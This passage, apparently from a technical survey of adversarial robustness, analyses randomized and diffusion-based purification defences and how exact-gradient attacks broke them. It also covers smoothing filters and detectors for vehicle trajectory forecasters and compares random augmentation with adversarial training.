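Gao and colleagues define robustness as the last column. By that measure the noise helps at first, and the benefit disappears as retraining and voting restore accuracy. The middle column is less kind to the defence, because at no stage does the noise make the classifier right more often under attack. It raises the survival rate only by spoiling many of the fragile answers beforehand. (If $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1, noise does raise accuracy under attack, but only from below 50 per cent towards 50, as guessing would.)

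Their experiments on Imagenette support the same conclusion. They applied up to six BaRT transformations and retrained the classifier on the transformed images. Accuracy on ordinary images rose above 90 per cent, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100 per cent. When they used Gaussian noise instead, attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label went from almost impossible to significantly more effective. They did not run the full defence with 25 transformations because training it required too much computation.

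The argument requires invariance to hold for adversarial images also, but retraining on transformed photographs teaches the model invariance only for clean photographs. A preprocessor could in principle remove perturbations while leaving ordinary inputs unchanged. The half-metre rounding grid does this for a car in the middle of its lane when the perturbation bound is 0.2 metres. Gao and colleagues accept this possibility and recommend looking for randomness that affects only adversarial inputs.

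A second premise is that retraining only restores what the noise has damaged. This holds in the one-number model, where retraining can only move the threshold, but some results suggest that a deep network may also become less sensitive to small changes. On ImageNet networks trained with heavy noise, PGD produced the attacker's chosen label only 40.3 per cent of the time with 100 steps and ten draws per step, and 34.8 per cent with 1,000 steps and one draw per step. Gao and colleagues would attribute this resistance to the network, not the preprocessor. A user of the whole system benefits either way, but if the resistance comes from the network, the noise may no longer be needed at prediction time.

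The attacker must also know the transformations or be able to infer them. Gao and colleagues concede that randomness hinders an attacker who can make only a few queries.

### How DiffPure cleans an image

Purification tries to change adversarial images while leaving ordinary ones recognisable, which the invariance argument does not rule out. The best-known recent example is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little of it at a time.

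DiffPure first adds random noise $\eta$ to the input,

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta ,$$

and then runs the diffusion model's denoising steps from that point back to a clean image, which goes to an ordinary classifier. At the setting for CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ is about 0.9 under the usual noise schedule. The noise in each colour value is then about five times as large as the biggest change the attacker may make. The hope is that it drowns the perturbation but leaves enough of the picture for the model to restore. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much erases the object, so the level needs tuning.

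The case for DiffPure rests on experiments because its mathematical support is weak. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and adversarial images become more similar as noise increases, but this does not guarantee the right label for any particular image. Their upper bound on the distance between the purified and clean images is the full size of the perturbation plus terms that grow with the noise, so it is smallest when there is no purification.

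Results for diffusion-based purification looked very good in 2022. On CIFAR-10, at a bound of 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.6 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.2 per cent for the best adversarially trained network of the same design trained without extra data. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it scored 40.9 and 44.4 per cent with two classifiers, also ahead of adversarial training.

### Why the gradients were wrong

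To attack DiffPure through its whole pipeline, an attacker has to differentiate through every denoising step, and there can be dozens. The standard method stores the intermediate results of each step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that five steps with a 2-gigabyte model took up to 25 gigabytes of memory.

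Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process and recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. This takes little memory, regardless of the number of denoising steps. The gradient is correct in theory, but in practice its accuracy is limited by the numerical solver.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate that covers the same total amount of denoising in fewer, longer steps, and differentiated through those steps directly. The resulting gradient is still approximate, but DiffPure's accuracy under PGD with EOT fell from 74.4 to 46.8 per cent.

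Gradient checkpointing removes the need to approximate the gradient. It stores only the image at each step and recomputes the network's internal values during the backward pass. This took roughly twice as long in tests by Du, Hill and Cai (2026), reported in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. *ADBM* (2024) and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had already used checkpointing with PGD and EOT, and both concluded that earlier tests of DiffPure had been too weak.

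These are the successive results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, all at a bound of 8/255:

| Test | Gradients | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Adjoint | PGD with EOT | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Surrogate | PGD with EOT | 46.8% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact | APGD with EOT | 42.8% |
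| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact | PGD with EOT | 41.8% |

Du and colleagues used 510 images, so their figures have a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 percentage points. The difference between the results with surrogate and exact gradients could therefore be due to chance, but the drop from about 70 per cent is too large for that. On ImageNet, they measured 22 and 34 per cent where Nie and colleagues had reported 40.9 and 44.4. That test used only 100 images. Accuracy on purified but unattacked images was about 10 points higher than in the original study, so the images seem to have been easier than average.

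Whether later attacks broke DiffPure depends on how the perturbation is bounded. DiffPure no longer outperforms adversarial training when the bound limits the change to each colour value. When the bound limits the perturbation's Euclidean size instead, DiffPure kept 70.0 per cent accuracy in a single run and 77.7 per cent when Du and colleagues combined 50 purifications per image, compared with an original figure of 78.6 per cent.

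In the original study, Nie and colleagues also tested a denoising process without randomness. It kept only 39.9 per cent accuracy, 31 points less than the random version, which they took as evidence that randomness protects against attack. Attacks using exact gradients have since reduced the random version's accuracy to nearly the same level, so most of the gap probably arose because the original attack had difficulty with the random version.

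Other purifiers lost more accuracy. GDMP, also based on diffusion, fell from 75.6 per cent under BPDA to 24.1 under Lee and Kim's surrogate gradients, and DISCO, which rebuilds images with another kind of network, fell from 47.2 to zero. An energy-based purifier that takes 1,500 small random steps per image scored 54.9 per cent under BPDA with EOT, but Du and colleagues reduced a slightly modified version to 6.1 per cent.

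BPDA does little against DiffPure when it uses the identity to approximate the purifier. In tests by Du and colleagues, DiffPure kept 86 per cent accuracy under this attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation. Averaging filters, Gaussian blur and JPEG compression change ordinary images only slightly, so the identity approximates them fairly well, whereas a diffusion purifier regenerates much of the image even if it has not been attacked.

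Attacks can also look stronger than they are. *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds an objective to disturb the intermediate denoising steps, reported 46.9 per cent accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues purified each of its adversarial images 50 times and combined the results, accuracy was 61.6 per cent. They attribute such discrepancies to counting an attack as successful the first time a random purification leads to a wrong label. That measure may be the relevant one for an attacker who needs only one success, but it can't be compared with scores that measure typical behaviour.

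### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Not all recent evaluations use exact gradients. *NADD* (2026) still calls the surrogate process the most precise approximation available. *PurSAMERE* (2026) makes its purifier deterministic, which removes random noise from the gradients, but tests it with BPDA, the method that overestimated the robustness of the purifiers above. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA with the identity function to attack diffusion models that clean sound recordings. Audio may behave differently from images, but until someone tests these audio purifiers with exact gradients, the paper's adaptive results are best read as upper limits on robustness.

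*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents gradient obfuscation as an advantage of its defence. Its blurring step uses software operations that block the attacker's gradients, and the paper attributes significantly higher accuracy under white-box attack to these operations. An attacker with a copy of the system can rewrite them to let the gradients through. The blur itself may also improve robustness, but this test can't separate that effect from the blocked gradients.

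A similar break in the gradient can happen by accident when a purifier cleans an image by running an optimisation on it. *TARO* (2026) points out that standard software treats the gradients inside that optimisation as constants by default. The attack then omits the second-derivative terms, even though the code appears to differentiate through the whole defence.

The computation needed for a thorough test is still a problem, even for short purifiers. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked one with only nine diffusion steps through its exact gradients, which took two high-end graphics processors two days. Of 64 images that the system had classified correctly, nine (14.1 per cent) survived. This figure is an estimate of the worst case, and some of the failures may not be due to the attack, because random purification occasionally spoils an image by itself.

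*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests diffusion purifiers on AI agents that make decisions from images of web pages. It differentiates exactly through the purifiers and checks whether the attack has converged. For one purifier it had not, since running the attack longer on 20 shop pages lowered accuracy by another 15 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.5 to 30). When the researchers raised the perturbation bound to 128/255, enough to turn any pixel under the attacker's control mid-grey, accuracy was still 30 to 35 per cent. Whether that is suspiciously high depends on how much of the page the attacker controls and how often the agent would succeed by guessing.

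### What carries over to forecasting

The results for BaRT and DiffPure support the earlier advice to attack a moving average through its exact derivative. Computing that derivative over six positions takes a few lines of code and almost no memory, so evaluators lack the excuse for approximating it that they once had with diffusion models.

The invariance argument concerns random transformations, but retraining can also undo a fixed filter. The three-point moving average over six positions, with a two-point average at each end of the track, is invertible. A forecaster trained on smoothed tracks could therefore in principle reconstruct the original positions exactly and reproduce the undefended forecast, including its worst-case error of 3 metres in the earlier example. Training pushes the network towards this whenever the detail suppressed by smoothing helps prediction.

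Randomised defences have a further weakness in traffic, because a car makes a new forecast about every half second. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) warns that randomness helps an attacker who can keep trying. If a perturbation has a one-in-ten chance of fooling each independent draw, it has an 88 per cent chance of working at least once in twenty draws. However, a single bad forecast may not cause a dangerous manoeuvre, and successive forecasts use different stretches of the track.

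A purifier's performance depends heavily on its training data, probably for tracks as well as images. When Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on photographs of food, accuracy under attack was 7.7 per cent, compared with 35.5 per cent for the same type of model trained on CIFAR-10. Tracks would also be harder to purify if the attacker has to drive the perturbed path, because that path is already plausible and a model of normal driving has less to correct. Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use, though a model for twelve numbers could be far smaller.

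Other findings depend on the size of images. Suppose a score responds equally to all $d$ input numbers, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Changing every number by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction moves the score by $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, while random noise of the same size typically moves it by only about $\varepsilon$. The ratio is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 3.5 for a track of twelve numbers, so noise can match the effect of a deliberate perturbation more easily on a track. With a 1-metre bound, though, this would still take noise of about 3.5 metres, which is too much for any forecast to be useful.

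An image defence that halves an attack's effect on the class scores may still fail on every image, because accuracy measures only whether the label changed. In forecasting, halving the deviation can be useful. The moving average in the earlier example reduced the worst error from 3 metres to 1.67, below Zhang and colleagues' half-lane threshold of 1.85 metres.

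## What a smoothing filter removes from an attacked trajectory

A moving average can't prevent a gradient search from finding harmful inputs, so any lasting protection must come from weakening perturbations before they reach the forecaster. According to *Prediction-ADV*, the project page of Zhang and colleagues, their three-point average is meant to filter out the perturbation's high-frequency pattern. Whether this hinders an attacker depends on how much of that pattern a perturbation needs to be harmful.

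### The gradient through the filter

Write the filter as a matrix $A$, so that the smoothed track is $s'=As$. Let $L$ be the attacker's objective and $g_i=\partial L/\partial s'_i$ its gradient at the forecaster's input. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_s L=A^{\top}\nabla_{s'}L,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=\tfrac13\,(g_{j-1}+g_j+g_{j+1})$$

for positions away from the ends of the track. The attacker runs the forecaster as usual and then averages its gradient over three neighbouring positions. $A$ is the same for every input, so this gradient is exact everywhere.

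Zhang and colleagues write that their method relies on the physical properties of trajectories instead of gradient obfuscation, and that it therefore doesn't matter if the attacker knows the filter's gradients. The first claim is right, but the second doesn't follow from it. In the earlier worked example, the attacker who ignored the filter caused no error, while the one who optimised through it caused an error of 1.67 metres. Zhang and colleagues do give the attacker these gradients in their tests.

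Linearity also means that $A(s+\delta)=As+A\delta$, so the forecaster receives the smoothed track plus the smoothed perturbation. Since the weights are positive and add up to 1, no smoothed displacement is larger than the largest original one. The filter thus shrinks the set of perturbations that reach the model, and its usefulness as a defence depends on which ones it excludes.

### The frequency response

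Suppose the perturbation is a wave, $\delta_i=D\cos(\omega i)$, that repeats every $n$ frames, so that $\omega=2\pi/n$. The two neighbours of any point on the wave add up to $2\cos\omega$ times the point itself. The filter therefore returns the same wave, multiplied by

$$H(\omega)=\frac{1+2\cos\omega}{3}.$$

A constant offset has $\omega=0$ and passes through the filter unchanged. A wave with a period of 12 frames keeps 91 per cent of its amplitude, a 6-frame wave keeps 67 per cent, and a 3-frame wave is removed entirely. A perturbation that alternates between left and right at every frame keeps 33 per cent with its sign reversed, so a shift to the left reaches the forecaster as a smaller shift to the right. Any perturbation is a sum of such waves, so the filter leaves a slow swerve almost intact but removes most of a zigzag.

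These figures are per frame, so the filter's effect depends heavily on the sampling rate. A wave lasting three seconds spans six frames at Apolloscape's 2 Hz. At 5 Hz, the rate of the motorway dataset NGSIM, it spans 15 frames and keeps 94 per cent of its height after filtering. At 10 Hz it keeps 99 per cent. Baidu Apollo 6.0, the driving software that Zhang and colleagues attacked in a simulator, takes two seconds of history at 10 Hz as input. A three-point average would have almost no effect there. Zhang and colleagues tested their filter only on Apolloscape.

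### What the attack limits already forbid

Besides the 1-metre bound, the attack must stay within limits on acceleration and its rate of change. For Apolloscape, Zhang and colleagues give limits of 1.912 m/s² and 3.154 m/s³ sideways, and 9.914 m/s² and 16.836 m/s³ along the direction of travel.

They don't report how these limits interact with the filter, but the calculation is short. Take a car driving steadily in a straight line, so that the whole allowance is available for the perturbation. Let $\Delta t$ be the time between frames, here half a second. Taking differences between successive frames multiplies a wave's height by $2\sin(\omega/2)/\Delta t$. Two rounds of differences give the acceleration and three give its rate of change. With limits $a_{\max}$ and $j_{\max}$ on these, the largest permitted wave has height

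$$D_{\max}=\min\left(1,\ \frac{a_{\max}\,\Delta t^2}{4\sin^2(\omega/2)},\ \frac{j_{\max}\,\Delta t^3}{8\sin^3(\omega/2)}\right)\text{ metres.}$$

| Wave | Sideways, permitted (m) | Sideways, after filter (m) | Lengthwise, permitted (m) | Lengthwise, after filter (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 frames | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 6 frames | 0.39 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 frames | 0.08 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
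| Alternating | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.26 | −0.09 |

Sideways, the filter is most effective against a zigzag, which the limits already hold to 5 centimetres. A slow wave, which the limits allow to reach the full metre, keeps 91 centimetres after filtering. Lengthwise, the limits are about five times looser, so there is more for the filter to remove. It takes a third of a metre off a 6-frame wave that the limits do not reduce.

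An exact identity says the same without any waves. For every position with two neighbours,

$$s'_i-s_i=\tfrac13\,(s_{i-1}-2s_i+s_{i+1})=\frac{\Delta t^2}{3}\,a_i ,$$

where $a_i$ is the acceleration at that frame. The filter moves a position in proportion to its acceleration, which is exactly what the attack limits cap. On this steadily driven Apolloscape car it can shift a position sideways by at most 16 centimetres and lengthwise by at most 83.

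The table leaves out the start and end of the attack. When Zhang and colleagues check the limits, they include three unperturbed positions before the perturbed stretch and three after it, so the track can't jump to a constant 1-metre offset. Half of a 12-frame wave still meets the limits. With the true path on either side, sideways shifts of 0.26, 0.71, 0.97, 0.97, 0.71 and 0.26 metres need no more than 1.04 m/s² of acceleration and 3.03 m/s³ of jerk. The filter lowers the peak shift from 0.97 to 0.88 metres.

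The frequency analysis is also only approximate with six observed frames. A 12-frame wave doesn't complete a cycle in that time, and the filter treats the ends of the track differently from the middle. For example, the filter should erase the 3-frame pattern 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0. If it averages only two positions at each end, the first five smoothed values are zero, but the newest, which usually matters most to the forecast, is −0.5.

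### The newest position

The newest position has no later neighbour. The formula that Zhang and colleagues print stops one frame short of the end of the track, so it doesn't define a smoothed value there. A designer has to choose one, and the choice matters more than it may appear. Consider a car travelling at 10 metres per second, with observed positions 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 metres along the road:

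| Rule for the newest position | Smoothed value (true value 25 m) | Last step (true value 5 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Average the last two positions | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Count the newest position twice | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| Treat the missing neighbour as zero | 15 | −5 |
| Extrapolate the missing neighbour in a straight line | 25 | 5 |

Averaging the last two positions halves the car's apparent speed. Using zero for the missing next position makes the car appear to reverse, at least in these coordinates. Extrapolating that position along a straight line works for steady driving, but the filter then returns the newest position unchanged, so any perturbation there passes through in full. Another option is to wait for the next frame, which makes every forecast half a second out of date.

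The effect on an attack is easiest to see with a forecaster that repeats the last observed step for all six future positions. Its average forecast displacement is $4.5s_6-3.5s_5$. The forecaster, the filter and the limits are all linear, so linear programming gives the exact worst case. The next table shows the largest average forecast shift, in metres, that an adaptive attack can cause for the steadily driven car, again with the true path on either side of the perturbed stretch.

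| Defence | 1-metre bound only | All sideways limits | All lengthwise limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 1.52 | 4.16 |
| Filter, newest position unchanged | 5.67 | 1.53 | 3.53 |
| Filter, last two positions averaged | 3.33 | 0.69 | 2.60 |
| The same, with the forecaster corrected for the lost speed | 6.33 | 1.58 | 4.74 |

If the 1-metre bound were the only restriction, the filter would help under every rule. Once the sideways limits also apply, it doesn't help at all when the newest position stays unchanged. One of the worst attacks on the unfiltered forecaster is a smooth swerve with shifts of 0.19, 0.60, 1.00, 1.00, 0.57 and 0.11 metres. The swerve ends with a fast return towards the middle of the lane, and the forecaster extends that motion far past the middle. The same swerve, unadjusted for the filter, still shifts the filtered forecast by 1.48 metres.

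Averaging the last two positions appears to cut the sideways shift by more than half, mostly because it makes the forecaster underestimate all movement, including the fake sideways movement. On the unattacked car at 10 metres per second, the forecaster's average error is 11.25 metres. The version in the last row corrects this by doubling the apparent last step and moving the newest position forward to match, so that the forecast for steady driving is exact again. The correction also removes the protection, and both worst cases end up slightly higher than with no filter.

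A neural network will not behave exactly like this forecaster, because it can use all six positions and the neighbouring traffic. Of the three networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, FQA is probably the closest, since they say it relies mainly on the last two observed positions. They suggest that smoothing helps FQA by reducing the perturbation on those two positions. They may be right, but the table shows how much such an effect can depend on the rule used at the end of the track.

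Two case studies by Zhang and colleagues are consistent with the difference between the sideways and lengthwise limits, though two cases can only illustrate it. Both used the GRIP++ forecaster, a 1-metre bound and attacks that had to keep working for three seconds, with augmentation and smoothing in training as the defence. In one, a car was moving into the victim's lane, and the attack made the forecaster predict that it would go straight, so the victim recognised the lane change 2.5 seconds late. The defence failed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the smoothness of the adversarial track. In the other, a car ahead varied its speed so that the forecaster predicted braking, and the average forecast error to the rear rose from 0.22 to 2.99 metres. Smoothing worked in this case because it evened out the changes in speed.

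### Smoothing only at prediction time

Adding the filter to a finished model avoids retraining, but the network then receives tracks unlike those it was trained on. By the identity above, the change is small in the middle of a track. The filter shifts a position there by 25 centimetres when the car brakes at 3 m/s², and not at all when it drives steadily. At the newest position, the two-point average shifts a car travelling at 10 m/s by 2.5 metres, even when it drives steadily.

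Zhang and colleagues measured a 28 per cent rise in error on normal tracks when they smoothed all inputs at prediction time but not in training, which they attribute to the mismatch with the training data. The rise is far smaller than the two-point average would cause in the step-repeating forecaster, so either they smoothed the newest position less or their networks rely less on the last step than that forecaster does.

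Smoothing the training data as well removes the mismatch, but the network may then learn to undo the filter. The corrected forecaster in the table shows how this can restore the attacker's influence.

### Smoothing only suspicious tracks

Smoothing only the tracks that a detector flags as adversarial could avoid most of the harm to normal forecasts. Zhang and colleagues tried two detectors. One is a support vector machine, a standard classifier, which uses the size and direction of the acceleration. The other, which worked better, computes the variance of the acceleration over the observed frames and flags the track for smoothing if the variance exceeds a threshold.

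Let $V$ be that variance and $\tau$ the threshold. The worst case for the combined system is the larger of two numbers:

$$\max\Big(\max_{V(s+\delta)\le\tau}\text{ADE}\big(f(s+\delta)\big),\ \max_{V(s+\delta)>\tau}\text{ADE}\big(f(A(s+\delta))\big)\Big),$$

with $\delta$ within the usual limits in both. An attacker who stays at or below the threshold faces the undefended forecaster. The detector therefore protects normal driving from the filter, but it also offers the attacker a way around it.

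An attacker can search for perturbations that keep $V$ from exceeding $\tau$ by changing the objective slightly, such as by subtracting a penalty whenever $V$ exceeds $\tau$. Plain PGD through the complete system may miss these perturbations because the decision to smooth is a step function, which has no useful gradient. This step mildly obfuscates the gradient, though the filter itself does not, and an attacker can get around it by searching the smoothed and unsmoothed cases separately. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the defence, but they describe no objective that rewards staying below the threshold.

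The swerve from the previous example shows how little the attacker may have to give up. Its sideways acceleration has a variance of 0.62 m²/s⁴ over the observed frames. A driver who travels steadily for half of the window and then brakes at 2 m/s² produces a variance of 1.0 m²/s⁴. If the rule uses the same threshold for sideways and forward acceleration, any threshold that flags the swerve also flags this ordinary braking. At the setting that caught 88 per cent of attacked tracks, the rule also flagged 27 per cent of normal ones.

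Variance of acceleration also penalises a zigzag much more heavily than a slow wave. The permitted 5-centimetre zigzag and the permitted 1-metre wave of 12 frames both score about 0.6, although the wave moves the car 20 times as far. An attacker who wants a low score from the detector will therefore choose slow perturbations, which the filter hardly weakens.

Evasion is harder to judge because of how Zhang and colleagues calibrated the detectors. They fitted them to normal tracks and randomly perturbed tracks, instead of tracks optimised to mislead the forecaster while avoiding detection. They also say they chose the thresholds to maximise the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms, but that area summarises performance at all thresholds, so it can't be used to choose one.

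Newer attacks tend to be smooth even when the attacker isn't trying to evade a detector. In their 2026 study, Schumann and colleagues perturb a car's control inputs instead of its positions, partly because simple filters don't easily detect the result. The perturbed path is smooth because converting acceleration to position means summing it twice, which amplifies slow changes more than fast ones. With data sampled at 2 Hz, an acceleration wave of a given amplitude displaces the car about 15 times as far if it repeats every 12 frames as it does if it changes sign every frame.

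A better detector might use more than the variance of acceleration. *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories* (Jiao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats attacked histories as anomalies and uses learned representations to find them. An attacker who knows such a detector can add its score to the attack objective, as Carlini and Wagner did with the image detectors. The detector would then have to distinguish ordinary driving from harmful tracks chosen to resemble it.

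## Why random augmentation differs from adversarial training

Random augmentation and adversarial training both teach a network on perturbed inputs, but the designer chooses the perturbations differently. With $R$ for a random distribution over the permitted set $S$, augmentation solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim R}\ L(\theta,\,X+\delta,\,Y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training replaces the inner average with the maximum, $\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,X+\delta,\,Y)$.

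The average loss over $S$ can't exceed the maximum, so a network can do well on the random augmentation objective and badly on the adversarial training objective. This happens when a few perturbations in $S$ cause large errors but random draws seldom include them.

### The gap for a linear predictor

Take a predictor that adds up $n$ input numbers, each multiplied by the same weight $w$. An attacker who may change every number by up to $\varepsilon$ pushes them all in the same direction and shifts the output by $nw\varepsilon$. Random augmentation draws each change uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, which gives it a variance of $\varepsilon^2/3$. The variances of independent changes add up, so the output typically shifts by $w\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}$, its standard deviation. The worst case exceeds this typical effect by a factor of

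$$\frac{nw\varepsilon}{w\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}}=\sqrt{3n}.$$

The worst-case damage is 6 times the standard deviation of the damage from random noise for the twelve coordinates of a track, and 96 times for the 3,072 numbers of a 32 × 32 colour image. (The earlier ratios of 3.5 and 55 were for noise with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$, which often exceeds the bound.) On a track, about one random draw in 500 does at least half the worst-case damage. On an image, half the worst case is 48 standard deviations from the mean, so no training run will include such a draw.

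The difference is greater still under a squared-error loss. If the predictor is exact on unperturbed inputs, random perturbations add $nw^2\varepsilon^2/3$ to the average loss, whereas the worst perturbation adds $n^2w^2\varepsilon^2$. The worst-case increase is 36 times the random one for the track and 9,216 times for the image, so augmentation penalises large weights far less.

This suggests augmentation may help more on short trajectories than on images, especially because forecasters rarely weight all coordinates equally. With unequal weights, the ratio is $\sqrt3$ times the sum of their absolute values, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For the forecaster that repeats the last observed step, $2s_6-s_5$, the ratio is only 2.3.

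The calculation assumes that every position can move independently, which isn't true of a car. Suppose a designer draws six random sideways shifts of up to 1 metre, then scales them all down by the same factor until they meet the Apolloscape limits on acceleration and its rate of change. For a steadily driven car, the largest remaining shift is typically about 10 centimetres. The smooth swerve in the previous section reaches 97 centimetres within the same limits, so training on these random shifts would include almost nothing like that swerve.

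Nonlinear models can depart from the formula in either direction. Suppose a forecaster wrongly predicts a lane change to the left whenever the newest offset is more than half a metre to the left. A quarter of uniform draws within 1 metre trigger the error, so augmentation gives the network many chances to correct it. If the forecaster instead makes the error only when all six offsets exceed 0.8 metres to the left, one draw in a million triggers it, but an attacker limited only by the 1-metre bound could produce that track at once.

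### Noise as a penalty on slope

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what small input noise does to a trained predictor. Let $y(x)$ be the prediction, $t$ the target and $\xi$ independent noise with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$ in each coordinate. Expanding the prediction to second order gives

$$y(x+\xi)\approx y(x)+\sum_i \xi_i\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}+\frac12\sum_{i,j}\xi_i\xi_j\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

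Squaring the error and averaging over the noise then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big(y(x+\xi)-t\big)^2\approx (y-t)^2+\eta^2\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2+\eta^2\,(y-t)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The last term depends on curvature and can be negative, but Bishop shows that it is negligible at the minimum, where the prediction almost equals the average target for each input, so positive and negative errors cancel. (His printed formula gives this term half the correct coefficient, which makes no difference once the term drops out.) This leaves the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the squared slope.

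The result requires small noise, plentiful data and a network flexible enough to fit the average target. For a linear predictor, the expansion is exact at any noise level, and the penalty equals the $nw^2\varepsilon^2/3$ calculated above. For a neural forecaster, perturbations of up to 1 metre may well be too large for the approximation to hold.

A flatter predictor is harder to attack. If each input coordinate can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest shift in the prediction is, to first order, $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes. Augmentation penalises the sum of the squared slopes, and lowering that usually lowers the sum of the absolute slopes too. Augmentation can therefore improve robustness without obfuscating gradients. The improvement is limited because the penalty acts on slopes near the training data and constrains them little in the rest of the permitted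 region.

The difference between the two sums affects which forecaster training selects. Many linear forecasters predict the next sideways offset exactly for a car that drifts at a constant speed. These are three of them:

| Forecaster | Weights on $s_1,\dots,s_6$ | Sum of squared slopes | Worst error with a 1-metre bound (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last step | 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 2 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
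| Fits a straight line to all six positions | −0.33, −0.13, 0.07, 0.27, 0.47, 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.93 |
| Uses only the oldest and newest positions | −0.20, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.20 | 1.48 | 1.40 |

Training on steady tracks with a little random noise favours the straight-line fit, which has the smallest sum of squares. Adversarial training with a small bound favours the forecaster in the last row, which has the smallest worst case. Compared with repeating the last step, augmentation achieves two thirds of the possible reduction in worst-case error without losing accuracy on these tracks. It would have a drawback in real traffic, because a forecaster that relies on older positions reacts later when a car changes speed or direction.

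### Errors in noise and the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect average and worst cases for classifiers. Suppose a linear classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the copies of an image that have Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The Euclidean distance from the original image to the nearest error is then

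$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value below which a share $\mu$ of a standard normal distribution lies. With 1 per cent errors at $\sigma=0.1$, $d$ is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 away from the original, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. With twelve input numbers, a typical noisy copy would lie 0.35 away, only one and a half times as far. A low error rate in noise therefore gives much less false comfort about a short track than about an image.

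Neural networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images approximately followed this relationship. They also apply a theorem that needs no assumption about the model. If the model misclassifies a share $\mu < 1/2$ of an image's noisy copies, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. Making noisy images robust to larger perturbations therefore requires the error rate on them to be very close to zero.

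If the relationship holds, training that reduces errors in noise should also move the nearest errors further away. In their experiments, training on Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness to small adversarial perturbations, though less than adversarial training did. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a much larger effect in a favourable setting, a controlled but highly nonlinear image task where they approximated training on unlimited data. Restricting the attacker to realistic inputs reduced adversarial errors by 90 per cent, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Real datasets are limited, which may explain part of the difference.

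Ford and colleagues also suggest checking new defences by measuring their accuracy in noise. They found that several defences researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing and padding, did not improve accuracy in Gaussian noise. The check is of little use for a model trained on such noise, because the model should do well whether or not it resists attack. Failing the check is also inconclusive. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues resists small adversarial perturbations but did no better in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to its strong nonlinearity.

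### Augmentation inside adversarial training

Training on noisy images doesn't ensure high accuracy on new ones. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of standard deviation 0.15, it classified 99.9 per cent of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5 per cent of noisy test images. Adversarial training has a similar problem, called robust overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising.

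More varied training data can help, and augmentation is one way to get them. The designer first alters an example at random, then attacks the altered version:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(\theta,\,A(X)+\delta,\,A(Y)\big)\Big].$$

Here $A$ is a random alteration of the image and, where necessary, its label. The objective still includes the maximum, so success with this combination is not evidence that random augmentation works on its own.

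Three earlier studies had found that augmentation beyond the usual random cropping didn't help adversarial training. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got a benefit by combining it with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\theta'+(1-\tau)\theta .$$

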